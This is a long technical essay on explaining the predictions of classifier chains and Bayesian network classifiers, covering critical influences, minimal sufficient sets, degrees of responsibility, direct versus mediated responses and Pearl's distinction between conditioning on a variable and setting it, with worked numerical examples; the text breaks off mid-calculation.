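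With no qualifications, the odds are about 5,900 to 1 against admission. Work experience multiplies the odds of admission by 216, and meeting the grade average multiplies them by about 262. Neither is enough to reach even odds, but together they multiply the odds by more than 56,000. Each input therefore has a large effect on the log-odds, and the redundancy appears only when the threshold turns the probability into a decision. In the "play outside" chain, by contrast, changing the pressure on the hot day did not change even the probability, because the chain passes on only the predicted class for rain.

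Albini and colleagues prove that potential influences can be used to look for critical ones. If a prediction has no critical influence, and changing one potential influence does not change the prediction, then the number of potential influences cannot rise. Some of them may become critical, though the theorem does not guarantee that any will at the next step.

A feature can also have a potential influence even though it played no part in the decision. Among applicants with work experience, the classifier admits those who met the grade average and those who both passed the exam and are applying for the first time. This rule has the same logical form as the one for the prisoner's death. The table includes an applicant with work experience who met the grade average and is applying for the first time, but failed the exam. The first application has a potential influence because it would decide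 the outcome for someone who passed the exam but missed the grade average. However, it played no part in this applicant's admission, and it is not a cause under the 2005 and 2015 definitions.

### How often a single change is enough

Albini and colleagues tested their explanations on three classifiers. The first two are naive Bayes classifiers. One predicts the party of members of the US Congress from 16 votes, with 89.3% accuracy, and the other predicts whether a prisoner will violate parole from eight features, with 87.3% accuracy. The third is *Child*, the network for diagnosing newborn babies, with seven variables as inputs and the rest as classes.

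| | Voting Records | Parole Violation | Child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 435 | 675 | 1,080 |
| Cases with at least one critical influence | 60 | 128 | 1,080 |
| Average share of variables in an explanation | 76% | 75% | 86% |
| Average share with a critical influence | 3% | 3% | 29% |

For 86% of the voting records and 81% of the parole records, there was no critical influence. *Child* has many more critical influences, but its explanations include influences on intermediate classes as well as on the disease, so the figures are not directly comparable. The average explanation lists at least three quarters of the variables. An explanation that names 12 of 16 votes, nearly all as potential influences, does little to help the reader decide which votes to look at.

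To test whether potential influences are useful in practice, Albini and colleagues simulated a step-by-step search for a different prediction. At each step, the program changed a critical influence if there was one. Otherwise it changed a potential influence, choosing the new value that left the fewest potential influences. The comparison program picked an input at random instead of a potential influence. Over 1,000 random seeds, using potential influences cut the average number of steps from 9.5 to 4.7 for the voting records and from 3.0 to 2.1 for the parole records. Potential influences are therefore useful, but random choice is easy to beat. Albini and colleagues did not compare these step counts with the smallest number of changes that would have worked.

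In one example of the search, the classifier predicted that a voting record belonged to a Republican, with 13 potential influences and no critical one. Changing the vote on the budget resolution did not change the prediction, but it made the vote on a physician fee freeze critical. Changing that vote as well switched the prediction to Democrat.

In the parole data, the classifier predicted that a white woman aged 39 to 46, a multiple offender convicted of larceny, would not violate parole. "White" and "female" were both critical, so changing either one, with the other seven features unchanged, would have made her a predicted violator. Albini and colleagues present this as a sign of possible racial or sexist bias. It is good evidence that the classifier used race and sex in this case, even though its other inputs may also contain information about them. However, this is a single record chosen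 as an illustration, and they do not report how often race or sex was critical. A classifier can also be biased when no input is critical. The bank rejects every woman who applies, but its rejection of the woman with bad credit has no critical influence among its inputs.

### Minimal sufficient sets

Instead of looking for changes that alter a decision, one can look for values that guarantee it. Shih and colleagues define what they call a prime-implicant explanation, which is a set of the present input values that fixes the decision whatever the other inputs are, and from which no value can be dropped without losing that guarantee. Other researchers call it an abductive explanation or a sufficient reason. (The terms vary: in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), a "sufficient reason" is a set of values that would lead to a different decision.)

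The applicant with all four qualifications has three minimal sufficient sets, each of which guarantees admission: work experience and the grade average; work experience, a first application and the exam; and the grade average, a first application and the exam. The applicant with no qualifications has five minimal sets that guarantee rejection, each a pair of missing qualifications. For example, an applicant who fails the exam and misses the grade average is rejected regardless of work experience.

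Sets of this kind make redundancy visible, since a decision with several of them has several separate justifications. They also have an exact relation to the changes that alter a decision. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* describes it as a duality, in which every minimal sufficient set shares at least one feature with every minimal set of features whose values can change the decision. The applicant with no qualifications could gain admission in three minimal ways:

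- work experience and the grade average;
- work experience, a first application and the exam;
- the grade average, a first application and the exam.

All five pairs that guarantee rejection contain a feature from each of these three sets. So a feature belongs to every minimal sufficient set exactly when changing it alone can alter the decision. *ExplAIner* (2026) calls a value that appears in every sufficient set a "necessary feature".

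For naive Bayes classifiers whose variables all have two values, Albini and colleagues prove the corresponding theorem that the critical influences are the values shared by all the minimal sufficient sets. With three or more values per feature, a critical influence still belongs to every minimal sufficient set, but a value can belong to all of them without being critical, because membership requires only that one alternative value change the decision. For example, in the base case of the "play outside" chain, treated as a single classifier from three inputs to one decision, the only minimal sufficient set is medium temperature and high pressure. High temperature would change the decision, but with low wind, low temperature would not, so temperature is not critical.

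This matters for the parole case, because some of its features have more than two values. The half of the theorem that still holds for such classifiers applies here. If "white" and "female" are critical, no set that omits either can guarantee the prediction, so both appear in every minimal sufficient set for that record. Albini and colleagues write instead that minimal sufficient sets would not reveal the bias, since the theorem does not hold for such classifiers. However, the sets cannot show that *every* other value of those features would have changed the prediction.

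Minimal sufficient sets also show what contributed to a decision better than potential influences do. Under the NESS test, proposed by the legal scholar Richard Wright, a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) shows that a definition motivated by this test agrees with the Halpern-Pearl definition under conditions that hold in all of Halpern and Pearl's examples. For the admitted applicant who failed the exam, the only minimal sufficient set is work experience and the grade average, which correctly leaves out the first application.

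The drawback of minimal sufficient sets is that there can be so many of them. For the 435 voting records, Albini and colleagues found more than 135,000, about 311 per record, whereas their own method always gives one explanation. The sets also don't show how confident the classifier is. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) aims to remove this limitation. For example, being a first-time applicant, together with the exam result and the grade average, guarantees admission, but the classifier's probability of admission is only 0.61 if the applicant has no work experience.

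A further problem with image classifiers is that the pixels outside a chosen set can take too many combinations of values to check them all. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, start from sets of pixels that reproduce the classification when the program masks the rest. Such a set may not be sufficient against a different background. In one photograph, a set was enough for "ladybug", but restoring a few more pixels changed the answer to a young newt. In another, the sufficient pixels gave "washbasin" a confidence of 0.04, compared with 0.6 for the full image.

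### Degrees of responsibility and the cost of combinations

The *degree of responsibility*, which Hana Chockler and Halpern introduced in 2004, is 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before changing the feature alters the decision. Unlike potential influence, it distinguishes a feature that needs one accompanying change from a feature that needs ten. *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (Bertossi, 2026) gives an example with four inputs. Changing the first alone alters the output, so its responsibility is 1. Changing the second alters the output only after two others have changed, so its responsibility is 1/3.

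For the applicant with no qualifications, the lack of work experience and the low grade average each have a responsibility of 1/2, because changing one alters the decision only if the other changes too. The earlier application and the failed exam each have a responsibility of 1/3. All four are potential influences, but the first two need fewer other changes to alter the decision.

Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly (2025), in *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae*, used responsibility to test popular explanation methods. They start from the formula "True or True", in which changing either input alone has no effect although both matter. They generated random logical formulas with 3 to 10 variables, trained neural networks to compute them perfectly, and measured how far each method's scores were from the exact responsibilities. On the hardest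 formulas, with 10 variables and operations such as "exclusive or", the average divergence (zero is a perfect match) was 0.269 for Shapley values, 0.105 for a gradient-based method and 0.072 for their own tool, B-ReX. B-ReX is designed to approximate responsibility, so this comparison favours it. The other methods may be measuring something else reasonably well.

Testing combinations of changes takes a lot of computation. Critical influences take about as long to find as supports and attacks, since both require changing only one variable at a time. For potential influences, Albini and colleagues give a running time proportional to the product of the numbers of values each variable can take. With 16 yes-or-no votes, that product is 65,536, which takes about 44 minutes at 40 milliseconds per prediction, and each additional vote doubles the time. Responsibility is also slow to compute, and Bertossi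 notes that the problem is intractable even when every feature has two values.

Shih and colleagues reduce the computation in practice by converting the whole classifier into a decision diagram, a branching chart that merges equivalent branches. Their diagram for a similar voting classifier has only 630 nodes, and finding all the minimal sufficient sets for one record takes about 0.02 seconds. For other classifiers, the diagram may grow exponentially with the number of features.

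The Halpern-Pearl definition requires a search for *some* set of variables that reveals the dependence when held fixed. Urbaniak and colleagues instead randomly sample sets of variables to hold fixed and average the results, which gives a score rather than a yes or no. The results matched those of the exact definition in all ten checks on a small artificial model. In the bank example, their method ranks gender above credit, but it ranks credit first when no variables are held fixed. Sampling can miss a dependence that only a few sets reveal, and in the worst case finding it takes as much computation as searching through all the sets.

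## Fixing an upstream class variable

In the base case, the chain predicts no rain and gives playing outside a probability of 0.912. An analyst can change the rain class instead of an input by overwriting the prediction with "rain" and leaving the wind, temperature and pressure alone. The analyst then reruns only the classifier that comes after it, the one for playing outside, and the probability falls to 0.036.

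The result shows how the play classifier uses rain. The rain classifier never runs, so its mistakes don't affect the result, but the result also can't show what would have led the chain to predict rain. Low pressure would have led to a rain prediction, and it also gives 0.036, because pressure affects the final prediction only through rain. High temperature would have led to a rain prediction too, but it gives 0.0005, because the play classifier also uses temperature directly. Using 0.036 for every day with a rain prediction would therefore be wrong by a factor of 66 when the prediction came from a change in temperature.

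Overwriting the rain variable leaves the probabilities of its possible causes unchanged, whereas conditioning on rain revises them. Concept bottleneck models, neural networks that predict named concepts before the final class, allow the same kind of overwriting.

### Total, direct and mediated response

Temperature is the interesting input in this chain because it acts in two ways. Changing it from medium to high raises the probability of rain from 0.21 to 0.93, so the rain prediction changes to "yes". The analyst can then let the play classifier receive both changes, only the new temperature, or only the new rain prediction:

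- both: 0.22 × 0.48 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.00004 for "yes", and 0.78 × 0.28 × 0.42 × 0.85 = 0.0780 for "no"
- temperature only: 0.22 × 0.48 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0021 for "yes", and 0.78 × 0.28 × 0.42 × 0.15 = 0.0138 for "no"
- rain only: 0.0015 for "yes" and 0.0408 for "no", the same products as after the change to low pressure

Dividing each "yes" by the sum of its pair gives the probabilities below.

| Response | Temperature used to predict rain | Temperature used to predict playing | Rain | Probability of playing | Fall | Change in log-odds |
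|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | Medium | Medium | No | 0.912 | – | – |
| Total | High | High | Yes | 0.0005 | 0.911 | −9.86 |
| Direct | Medium | High | No | 0.131 | 0.781 | −4.23 |
| Mediated | High | Medium | Yes | 0.036 | 0.876 | −5.63 |

These responses have counterparts in causal inference. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) illustrates them with a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may itself affect the disease. The *natural direct effect* compares treatment with no treatment, holding each patient's aspirin at the amount they would take untreated. For the *natural indirect effect*, the doctor withholds the drug but gives each patient the amount of aspirin they would have taken if treated.

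These effects are hard to measure in people. As Pearl explains, the only way to find out how much aspirin an untreated patient would take under treatment is to treat the patient, who is then no longer untreated. But an analyst can run a classifier on the same case as often as necessary, with any combination of old and new values, so measuring the three responses requires no statistical assumptions.

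Pearl also defines a *controlled* direct effect, in which the investigator picks the level of aspirin. In the chain, that means picking a value for rain instead of keeping the predicted one. With rain held at "yes", the change to high temperature lowers the probability of playing outside by 0.035 (from 0.036 to 0.0005), compared with 0.781 when rain is held at "no". The direct response therefore depends on the value at which the upstream class is held, so a report of the response needs to include that value.

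### When the parts add up

The direct and mediated falls sum to 1.657, much more than the total fall of 0.911 and more than 1, the most a probability can fall. High temperature and rain are each nearly enough to keep people indoors, so adding one when the other is already present has little further effect.

Direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect if they are taken in sequence. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) describes how Robins and Greenland did this in 1992 to find how much of the effect of quitting smoking on heart attacks bypasses high blood pressure. They first took the direct effect, with blood pressure held at its old level, and then the further change from letting blood pressure move. The direct effect divided by the total effect is the fraction that bypasses blood pressure.

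In the chain, changing the temperature first lowers the probability by 0.781, and then switching rain lowers it by the remaining 0.130, so 86% of the response bypasses rain. If rain is switched first, it lowers the probability by 0.876, which leaves 0.035 for the temperature, so only 4% bypasses rain. Both calculations are correct. There is no single answer for how much of the response passes through rain on the probability scale, because the amount depends on which variable is changed first.

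The changes in log-odds add up to −4.23 − 5.63 = −9.86 because the play classifier is naive Bayes, with separate terms for temperature and rain. The temperature term goes from 1.19 to −3.04 and the rain term from 1.88 to −3.75, whichever changes first. On the log-odds scale, 43% of the response does not pass through the rain prediction. *The Causal Effects for a Causal Loglinear Model* (2015) defines total, direct and indirect effects as odds ratios, which is the same idea before taking logarithms. The new temperature divides the odds of playing outside by 69 and the rain prediction divides them by 278, for a combined factor of about 19,000.

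This works whenever the later classifier's log-odds are a sum of one term for the changed input and another for the upstream classes, as in logistic regression without interaction terms. The upstream class can depend on the input in any way, so the rain classifier could be a neural network. But if the play classifier were a decision tree, or a Bayesian network with an arrow between temperature and rain, the effect of high temperature on the log-odds could depend on whether rain was predicted, and the sum would generally not hold.

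In an extreme case based on Pearl's example, a patient takes aspirin only when treated, and the drug works only with aspirin. The drug has no natural direct effect, because without treatment the patient takes no aspirin. If aspirin alone also does nothing, the indirect effect is zero too, yet treatment cures the patient. A classifier that approves a loan only when an input and an upstream class are both favourable can behave the same way. An analyst who measured only the direct and mediated responses would conclude that the input had no influence, whatever scale they used.

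### A reversal of sign

Direct and mediated responses can also point in opposite directions. Take a chain with one input x, which is 0 or 1, and one upstream class c, which the chain always predicts to be equal to x. Let the log-odds of the final class y be

−1 − x + 3c.

When x is 0, c is also 0, and the log-odds of −1 give y a probability of 0.27. Changing x to 1 also changes c to 1, which raises the log-odds to +1 and the probability to 0.73. If the analyst holds c at 0 instead, the log-odds fall to −2 and the probability to 0.12. So the same change in x makes y more likely if the analyst recomputes c and less likely if not. If the coefficient of x were −3 instead of −1, the direct effect of x and its effect through c would cancel, and the total response would be zero.

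Pearl gives a medical example from Hesslow (1976). Doctors suspected a birth-control pill of causing thrombosis, but the pill also prevents pregnancy, which raises the risk of thrombosis too. The pill's total effect on thrombosis depends on how likely a woman is to become pregnant without it, while its direct effect is a more stable biological fact.

In a classifier chain, the effect of an input on a later label's probability can change sign when an earlier label's probability is held fixed. *Classifier Chain Networks for Multi-Label Classification* (Touw and van de Velden, 2024) uses simulated data in which each label's probability depends on the probabilities of earlier labels. In the design with strong dependence, the first label has log-odds of 1 + 2x, and the second has log-odds of 3 + x − 6p₁, where p₁ is the first label's probability. Changing x from −1 to 0 lowers the second label's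 probability from 0.60 to 0.20. With p₁ held at its old value, the same change raises it from 0.60 to 0.80.

This conflict also makes the upstream label useful. The second label's probability falls from 0.67 at x = −2 to 0.15 at x = 1 and then rises to 0.28 at x = 2, a curve that a logistic regression on x alone cannot produce. Touw and van de Velden's chain, which fits all its classifiers together, got 25.1% of labels wrong in this design, compared with 29.1% for independent classifiers. In their design with weak dependence, where x affects the second label in the same direction both directly and through the first, the error rates were 14.5% for the chain and 14.4% for independent classifiers. Two artificial designs don't show how common reversals are in practice, but they suggest that a chain that clearly outperforms separate classifiers is a likely place to find one.

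Whether to report the direct or the total response depends on the question. In Pearl's hiring example, an American court asked whether the employer would have done the same if the employee had been of a different race or sex "and everything else had been the same", which is a question about the direct effect. But suppose an employer uses a chain that first predicts whether an applicant is qualified and then whether to invite them. Holding "qualified" at its predicted value tests only the second step. If the first classifier underrates women, the direct response will be zero but the total response will not, so an auditor needs both.

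### Recompute or hold

Testing whether medium temperature supports the prediction of playing outside requires deciding how to treat rain. Rago and colleagues do not specify this in the 2020 version of their paper.

Rago and colleagues' formal rule for support uses a modified input, which changes one assignment and keeps the others. An ordinary input assigns no value to rain, so the chain predicts rain again, and the test measures the total response. But when they introduce the rule in words, they add the condition "with all other influencers' values unchanged". Rain is an influencer of playing outside, so under this condition it stays at "no", and the test measures the direct response.

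Under the principle of dialectical monotonicity, changing a supporting value must always lower the probability. The principle compares only inputs for which every other influencer has the same value, whether predicted or assigned.

The "play outside" chain can't settle the choice between recomputing the upstream class and holding it fixed. With low pressure, the chain predicts rain at every temperature, so both methods give the same result. With high pressure, the probabilities differ, but temperature still gets the same label for playing outside on all 18 inputs, under both the strict rule and the looser one. Checking the published labels therefore won't reveal a problem.

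In the artificial chain with log-odds of −1 − x + 3c, the label for x depends on whether c is recomputed or held fixed. When x and c are both 1, the chain predicts y with a probability of 0.73. Setting x to 0 and recomputing c lowers this to 0.27, so the present value of x is a support. Setting x to 0 while c stays at 1 raises it to 0.88, so the present value is an attack. Rago and colleagues prove that their strict rule satisfies the monotonicity principle, which is true if the rule holds c fixed. If the rule recomputes c, the proof fails here, because x is a support and yet the probability rises when x changes and c does not. The combination of x = 0 and c = 1 is a legitimate test because their definition of an input allows it to assign a value to a class.

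The paper's definition of critical influence is clearer because it explicitly keeps the other influencers at their values, and the published results follow it. On a day with low wind, high temperature and high pressure, the chain predicts rain and not playing outside, and Rago and colleagues list no critical influence on playing outside. If they had recomputed rain after changing the temperature, temperature would have been critical, because either of the other two temperatures would have changed the prediction to playing outside.

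For these reasons, holding the other influencers fixed is also the better interpretation of support and attack. In the later published version, however, Rago and colleagues drop the condition about other influencers from their description of the strict rule but keep it for the looser one, while the formal definitions and the principle are essentially unchanged. The "set" operation in their 2023 paper recomputes the whole chain after a change to a feature. Implementing the modified input literally will give total responses, while following the wording will give direct ones.

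### Changing a single arrow

In the graph of the calculation order, arrows run from temperature to rain, from temperature to playing outside, and from rain to playing outside. An *edge intervention* changes the value that travels along one arrow and leaves the others alone. To get the direct response, the analyst passes "high" along the arrow from temperature to playing outside and "medium" along the arrow from temperature to rain. Swapping the two values gives the mediated response. To overwrite rain, the analyst changes only the value on the arrow from rain to playing outside.

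No single setting of the temperature can do this, because the chain would need both a hot and a mild value for the same day. Pearl makes the same point about the drug. If the manufacturer removes the side effect, patients still get headaches for other reasons, so the change disables the path from the drug to headaches rather than setting everyone's headache to "none".

*ARGORA* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple version of this idea. It has several language models debate a question and arranges their arguments in a tree, where each argument supports or attacks the one above it. A formula computes each argument's strength from its initial score and the strengths of the arguments below it. To measure an argument's influence, the program deletes the link between it and its parent, recomputes the strength of the main argument at the top, and takes the difference.

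In a tree, every argument has only one upward link, so it is clear which one to delete. Temperature has two outgoing arrows, so the analyst must specify one. Deleting an arrow also differs from sending a new value along it. Removing the play classifier's temperature factor lowers its base-case probability to 0.76, whereas giving it "high" as the temperature lowers the probability to 0.131. The first drop measures how much the information that the temperature is medium adds to the probability, and the second measures how the classifier responds to a different temperature.

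Naming the arrows matters more in longer chains, because an analyst who overwrites one class must also decide whether to recompute the classes after it. Touw and van de Velden's strong design has a third label, with log-odds of 0.5 − 0.5x + 2p₁ − 4p₂. At x = 0 its probability is 0.76. If the analyst overwrites p₁ with 0 and recomputes p₂, the probability falls to 0.04. If the analyst instead keeps p₂ at its old value, it falls only to 0.43. "Set the first label to no" could describe either calculation. Recomputing everything after the overwritten class is the natural default, and an analyst who does something else should say which arrows still carry old values.

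### Hard and soft passing

All the responses so far assume hard passing, so a change in the probability of rain has no effect on the play classifier until the rain prediction flips. When it flips, the play classifier receives the full change at once.

One way to use soft passing in the "play outside" chain is to run the play classifier for both values of rain and average the results, weighting each by its probability. In the base case, that gives

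0.79 × 0.912 + 0.21 × 0.036 = 0.73,

compared with 0.91 under hard passing.

On the day with low wind, high temperature and low pressure, changing only the pressure produced no response under hard passing, because the rain prediction did not flip. Under soft passing, the same change lowered the probability of rain from 0.9995 to 0.93 and raised the probability of playing outside from 0.0006 to 0.0099. That increase is small in absolute terms, but it multiplies the odds of playing outside by 16. A zero response under hard passing therefore means only that the upstream prediction did not flip, and the upstream classifier's probabilities may still have changed.

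Hard passing can exaggerate an input's effect as well as hide it. Suppose changing some input raised the probability of rain from 0.49 to 0.51 while everything else stayed as in the base case. The probability of playing outside would drop from 0.91 to 0.04 with hard passing, but by less than 0.02 with soft passing.

To measure a direct response under soft passing, the analyst holds the upstream probabilities and not a single class. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) describes the natural direct effect in just this way: the intermediate variable still arises at random, from the distribution it has when the input is at its baseline value. For the change from medium to high temperature, rain keeps its probability of 0.21:

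| Probability of playing outside | Hard passing | Soft passing |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | 0.912 | 0.729 |
| Total response | 0.0005 | 0.010 |
| Direct response | 0.131 | 0.104 |
| Mediated response | 0.036 | 0.099 |

Under soft passing, the direct and mediated changes in log-odds no longer add up to the total change. They are −3.15 and −3.20, which sum to −6.35, but the total change is −5.60. Averaging probabilities mixes the separate terms that made the log-odds additive. Touw and van de Velden instead pass probabilities as ordinary numbers that the next classifier multiplies by a coefficient, and in their model the changes still add up. In the example where x changed from −1 to 0, the direct change is +1, the mediated change is −2.77 and the total is −1.77.

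It is hard to say whether passing probabilities or passing classes predicts better. Touw and van de Velden compared their model, which passes probabilities, with an ordinary chain, which passes classes, using 200 simulated datasets for each design. When probabilities influenced later labels in the simulated data, their model got at least one label wrong in 57.0% of cases, compared with 60.6% for the ordinary chain. When the actual labels influenced later ones, the ordinary chain had the lower error rate, 67.7% compared with 74.5%, although its probabilities were still less accurate. Each method tends to do better on data that match its assumptions. Their model also fits all its classifiers jointly, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of passing probabilities.

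### True classes in training, predicted classes in use

A chain's response to an upstream class also depends on how its developers trained the later classifier. Senge, del Coz and Hüllermeier (2019), in *Rectifying Classifier Chains for Multi-Label Classification*, point out that training on true upstream classes and running on predicted ones breaks a basic assumption of machine learning, that training data and data in use come from the same distribution. If each prediction is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, the classifier in position j receives only correct upstream classes with probability (1 − ε)^(j − 1). With an error rate of 10%, this happens only 39% of the time for the tenth classifier. The problem may be worse in practice, because one wrong input makes the next mistake more likely.

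To test whether errors accumulate, Senge and colleagues trained chains with 500 random label orders on three standard datasets and compared performance at each position with that of an independent classifier. On two datasets, the chain did worse almost from the start and fell further behind at later positions. On the third, it did better at the first positions and worse at later ones. Results on simulated data were similar. When the labels depended strongly on one another, the chain could benefit with a small or moderate number of labels, but not with more than about 15.

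Senge and colleagues' remedy, *nested stacking*, trains each classifier on the predictions of the earlier ones instead of the true classes. It significantly lowered the share of wrong labels on eight of 11 datasets, but it significantly raised the share of cases with at least one wrong label on six and lowered it on only one. They note that the true classes may also be easier to learn from, since noisy predictions can obscure the relationship between one label and the next.

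The choice of training data changes the measured response itself. The play classifier's table comes from true rain, so it treats the absence of rain as strong evidence for playing outside. This does no harm in the example, because the rain classifier is right about all 18 cases. Suppose instead that it were wrong one time in five, regardless of the weather and of whether people play. If the developers had estimated the table from its predictions, the entry for "no rain" given play would be

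0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.79

instead of 0.98, and the entry for "no rain" given no play would be 0.29 instead of 0.15. Overwriting the prediction with "rain" in the base case would then lower the probability of playing outside from 0.81 to 0.32, and not from 0.91 to 0.04. In log-odds, the response would shrink from −5.63 to −2.21.

Each response would accurately measure its own classifier. The response is larger when the classifier treats every rain prediction as correct, and smaller when it has learned how often the predictions are wrong. The direct response to temperature would still be −4.23 in log-odds, because naive Bayes estimates each table separately. A logistic regression fits all its coefficients together, so less reliable rain predictions would probably shift some of the weight onto temperature and change the direct response too.

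## Setting a class variable and conditioning on it

So far, the analyst has given rain a new value by overwriting the rain prediction. For a class variable, Albini and colleagues' "set" operation instead uses the conditional probability P(T = t | x, V = a), which treats "V is a" as a fact about the case. Both calculations give the same result in the "play outside" chain, but the results can differ widely when a classifier leaves several classes uncertain at once. One class can even make another more probable under one calculation and less probable under the other.

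### Seeing and setting

A falling barometer is a reason to expect a storm, unless someone is squeezing it to change the reading. Pearl (2013), in *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*, first published in 1994, uses this example to show that ordinary conditional probability does not distinguish seeing a value from setting it. Conditioning on the barometer reading x gives the same probability of a storm in both cases. Pearl therefore keeps P(y | X = x) for seeing a value and writes P(y | do(X = x)) for setting it.

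The terms are easy to mix up. Pearl says he wrote "set(X = x)" in an earlier paper for what is now "do(X = x)". Albini and colleagues use "set", when applied to a class variable, for what Pearl calls an observation.

In a directed graph of variables, the probability of a complete combination of values is a product with one factor for each variable. Each factor depends on that variable's *parents*, the variables with arrows into it. Conditioning on X = x discards every combination in which X has another value and rescales the rest to add up to 1. Setting X to x discards the same combinations but removes the factor for X from the product instead of rescaling. On the graph, this cuts the arrows into X and leaves all the others in place. Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, describes the same step as replacing the function that determines X with a constant.

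Setting X can therefore change the probabilities only of variables reachable from X by following the arrows. Conditioning on X can also change the probabilities of variables before X, because they could explain its value.

Setting X is also a kind of conditioning on a variable that the original graph lacks. Pearl adds this variable as a switch with an arrow into X. When the switch is off, X depends on its parents as usual. When it is on, X takes the chosen value whatever its parents are. Conditioning on the switch being on gives the same result as cutting the arrows from X's parents. The two reports about the barometer differ because one includes the position of the switch.

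### An example with three classes

Suppose a probabilistic classifier chain predicts three yes-or-no classes, c₁, c₂ and c₃, in that order. The input stays the same throughout, so all the probabilities below are for one case. The probability that c₁ = 1 is 0.5. The probability that c₂ = 1 is 0.9 if c₁ = 1 and 0.1 if c₁ = 0. The probability that c₃ = 1 depends on both:

| c₁ | c₂ | Probability of this pair | Probability that c₃ = 1 |
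|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0.7 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.1 |

Conditioning on c₂ = 1 keeps the two rows with that value. Their probabilities add up to 0.5, and 0.45 of that belongs to c₁ = 1, so the probability of c₁ = 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.45/0.5 = 0.9. The probability of c₃ = 1 is then

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84.

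Setting c₂ to 1 removes the factors of 0.9 and 0.1 that connect c₂ to c₁. The probability of c₁ = 1 stays at 0.5, and the probability of c₃ = 1 is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60.

The same calculations for c₂ = 0 complete the comparison:

| Operation | Probability that c₁ = 1 | Probability that c₃ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Condition on c₂ = 1 | 0.9 | 0.84 |
| Condition on c₂ = 0 | 0.1 | 0.16 |
| Set c₂ to 1 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
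| Set c₂ to 0 | 0.5 | 0.40 |

Changing c₂ from 0 to 1 therefore raises the probability of c₃ by 0.68 under conditioning but only by 0.20 under setting. The 0.20 is the last classifier's response to c₂, because changing c₂ adds 0.2 at either value of c₁. The other 0.48 comes from c₁. Conditioning on c₂ = 1 instead of c₂ = 0 raises the probability of c₁ by 0.8, and c₁ adds 0.6 to the probability of c₃. Using 0.68 to measure how strongly the last classifier relies on c₂ would overstate that reliance more than threefold.

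With a different table, setting and conditioning can even move the probability in opposite directions. Suppose c₂ = 1 lowers the last classifier's probability for c₃, so that its four probabilities, in the same order as the rows above, are 0.7, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.3. Setting c₂ to 1 instead of 0 lowers the probability of c₃ from 0.60 to 0.40. Conditioning on c₂ = 1 instead of c₂ = 0 raises it from 0.36 to 0.64, because c₂ = 1 is strong evidence for c₁, and c₁ greatly raises the probability of c₃. In terms of support and attack, c₂ = 1 supports c₃ = 1 under conditioning and attacks it under setting.

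This affects the explanations of Albini and colleagues, who use the conditional formula to label one class as a positive or negative reason for another. They say the comparison leaves the values of the other relevant variables unchanged, but conditioning on c₂ here also changes the probability of c₁. Their explanation would therefore list c₂ as a positive reason for c₃, even though c₂ makes c₃ less likely when c₁ is fixed at either value. The formula still meets their formal requirement, which uses the same conditional probability, but the label no longer means what a reader would expect.

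### When the two agree

Both calculations average the same two numbers, the probability of c₃ with c₁ = 1 and with c₁ = 0. Only the weights differ:

- conditioning: P(c₃ | c₂) = Σ P(c₁ | c₂) × P(c₃ | c₁, c₂)
- setting: P(c₃ | do(c₂)) = Σ P(c₁) × P(c₃ | c₁, c₂)

Both sums run over the values of c₁. Because c₁ has only two values, subtracting one sum from the other leaves a single product:

[P(c₁ = 1 | c₂) − P(c₁ = 1)] × [P(c₃ | c₁ = 1, c₂) − P(c₃ | c₁ = 0, c₂)].

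For c₂ = 1, the gap between 0.84 and 0.60 is (0.9 − 0.5) × (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.24. The gap is zero when either bracket is zero. The left bracket is zero if c₂ carries no information about c₁, and the right bracket is zero if the last classifier's output does not depend on c₁ given c₂. If c₁ directly influences both c₂ and c₃, it is a *common cause*, and setting c₂ will give a different result from conditioning on it.

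Conditioning on c₂ and setting it also give the same result when c₁ is fixed, because observing c₂ can't revise a known value. With c₁ fixed at 1, conditioning on c₂ = 1 and setting c₂ to 1 both give 0.9. The same holds if the chain has no class before c₂, because there is nothing to revise. Pearl proves the general rule that once the values of all of X's parents are known, observing X and setting X give the same probabilities.

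This explains why conditioning and overwriting give the same result in the "play outside" chain. Rain is its only upstream class, and the input fixes all the features. Any ordinary chain with hard passing fixes each class before moving on to the next. In Albini and colleagues' definition of a chain, later classifiers treat an earlier class as a feature value, so conditioning on it and overwriting it are the same calculation. The two differ in probabilistic chains and Bayesian networks that sum over classes whose values aren't fixed.

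For conditioning and setting to agree, the analyst must also measure the effect on a class that comes after the changed one. If the analyst looks at c₁ instead of c₃, conditioning on c₂ = 1 gives 0.9 and setting c₂ = 1 gives 0.5, regardless of c₃'s table or whether c₃ exists.

Conditioning is also undefined for a value with probability zero. Albini and colleagues' toy financial chain predicts a drop in consumer confidence and then a problematic external event. When the currency has lost value, the housing market is unhealthy and the news is bad, the chain gives the drop in confidence a probability of 1. The formula therefore has no cases with that input and no drop in confidence to average over. An analyst can still overwrite the prediction with "no drop" and run the next classifier.

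### The direction of the arrows

Cutting the arrows into a variable is straightforward once their direction is clear, but in a Bayesian network classifier it often isn't. For example, the naive Bayes classifier for playing outside has arrows from playing outside to wind, temperature and rain, although it calculates the probability of playing outside from those three variables.

Applying Pearl's rule to the arrows of this network gives a strange result. To set rain, the analyst cuts the arrow from playing outside to rain, which removes the rain factor from both products. In the base case, that leaves

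- play yes: 0.22 × 0.48 × 0.72 = 0.0760
- play no: 0.78 × 0.28 × 0.22 = 0.0480

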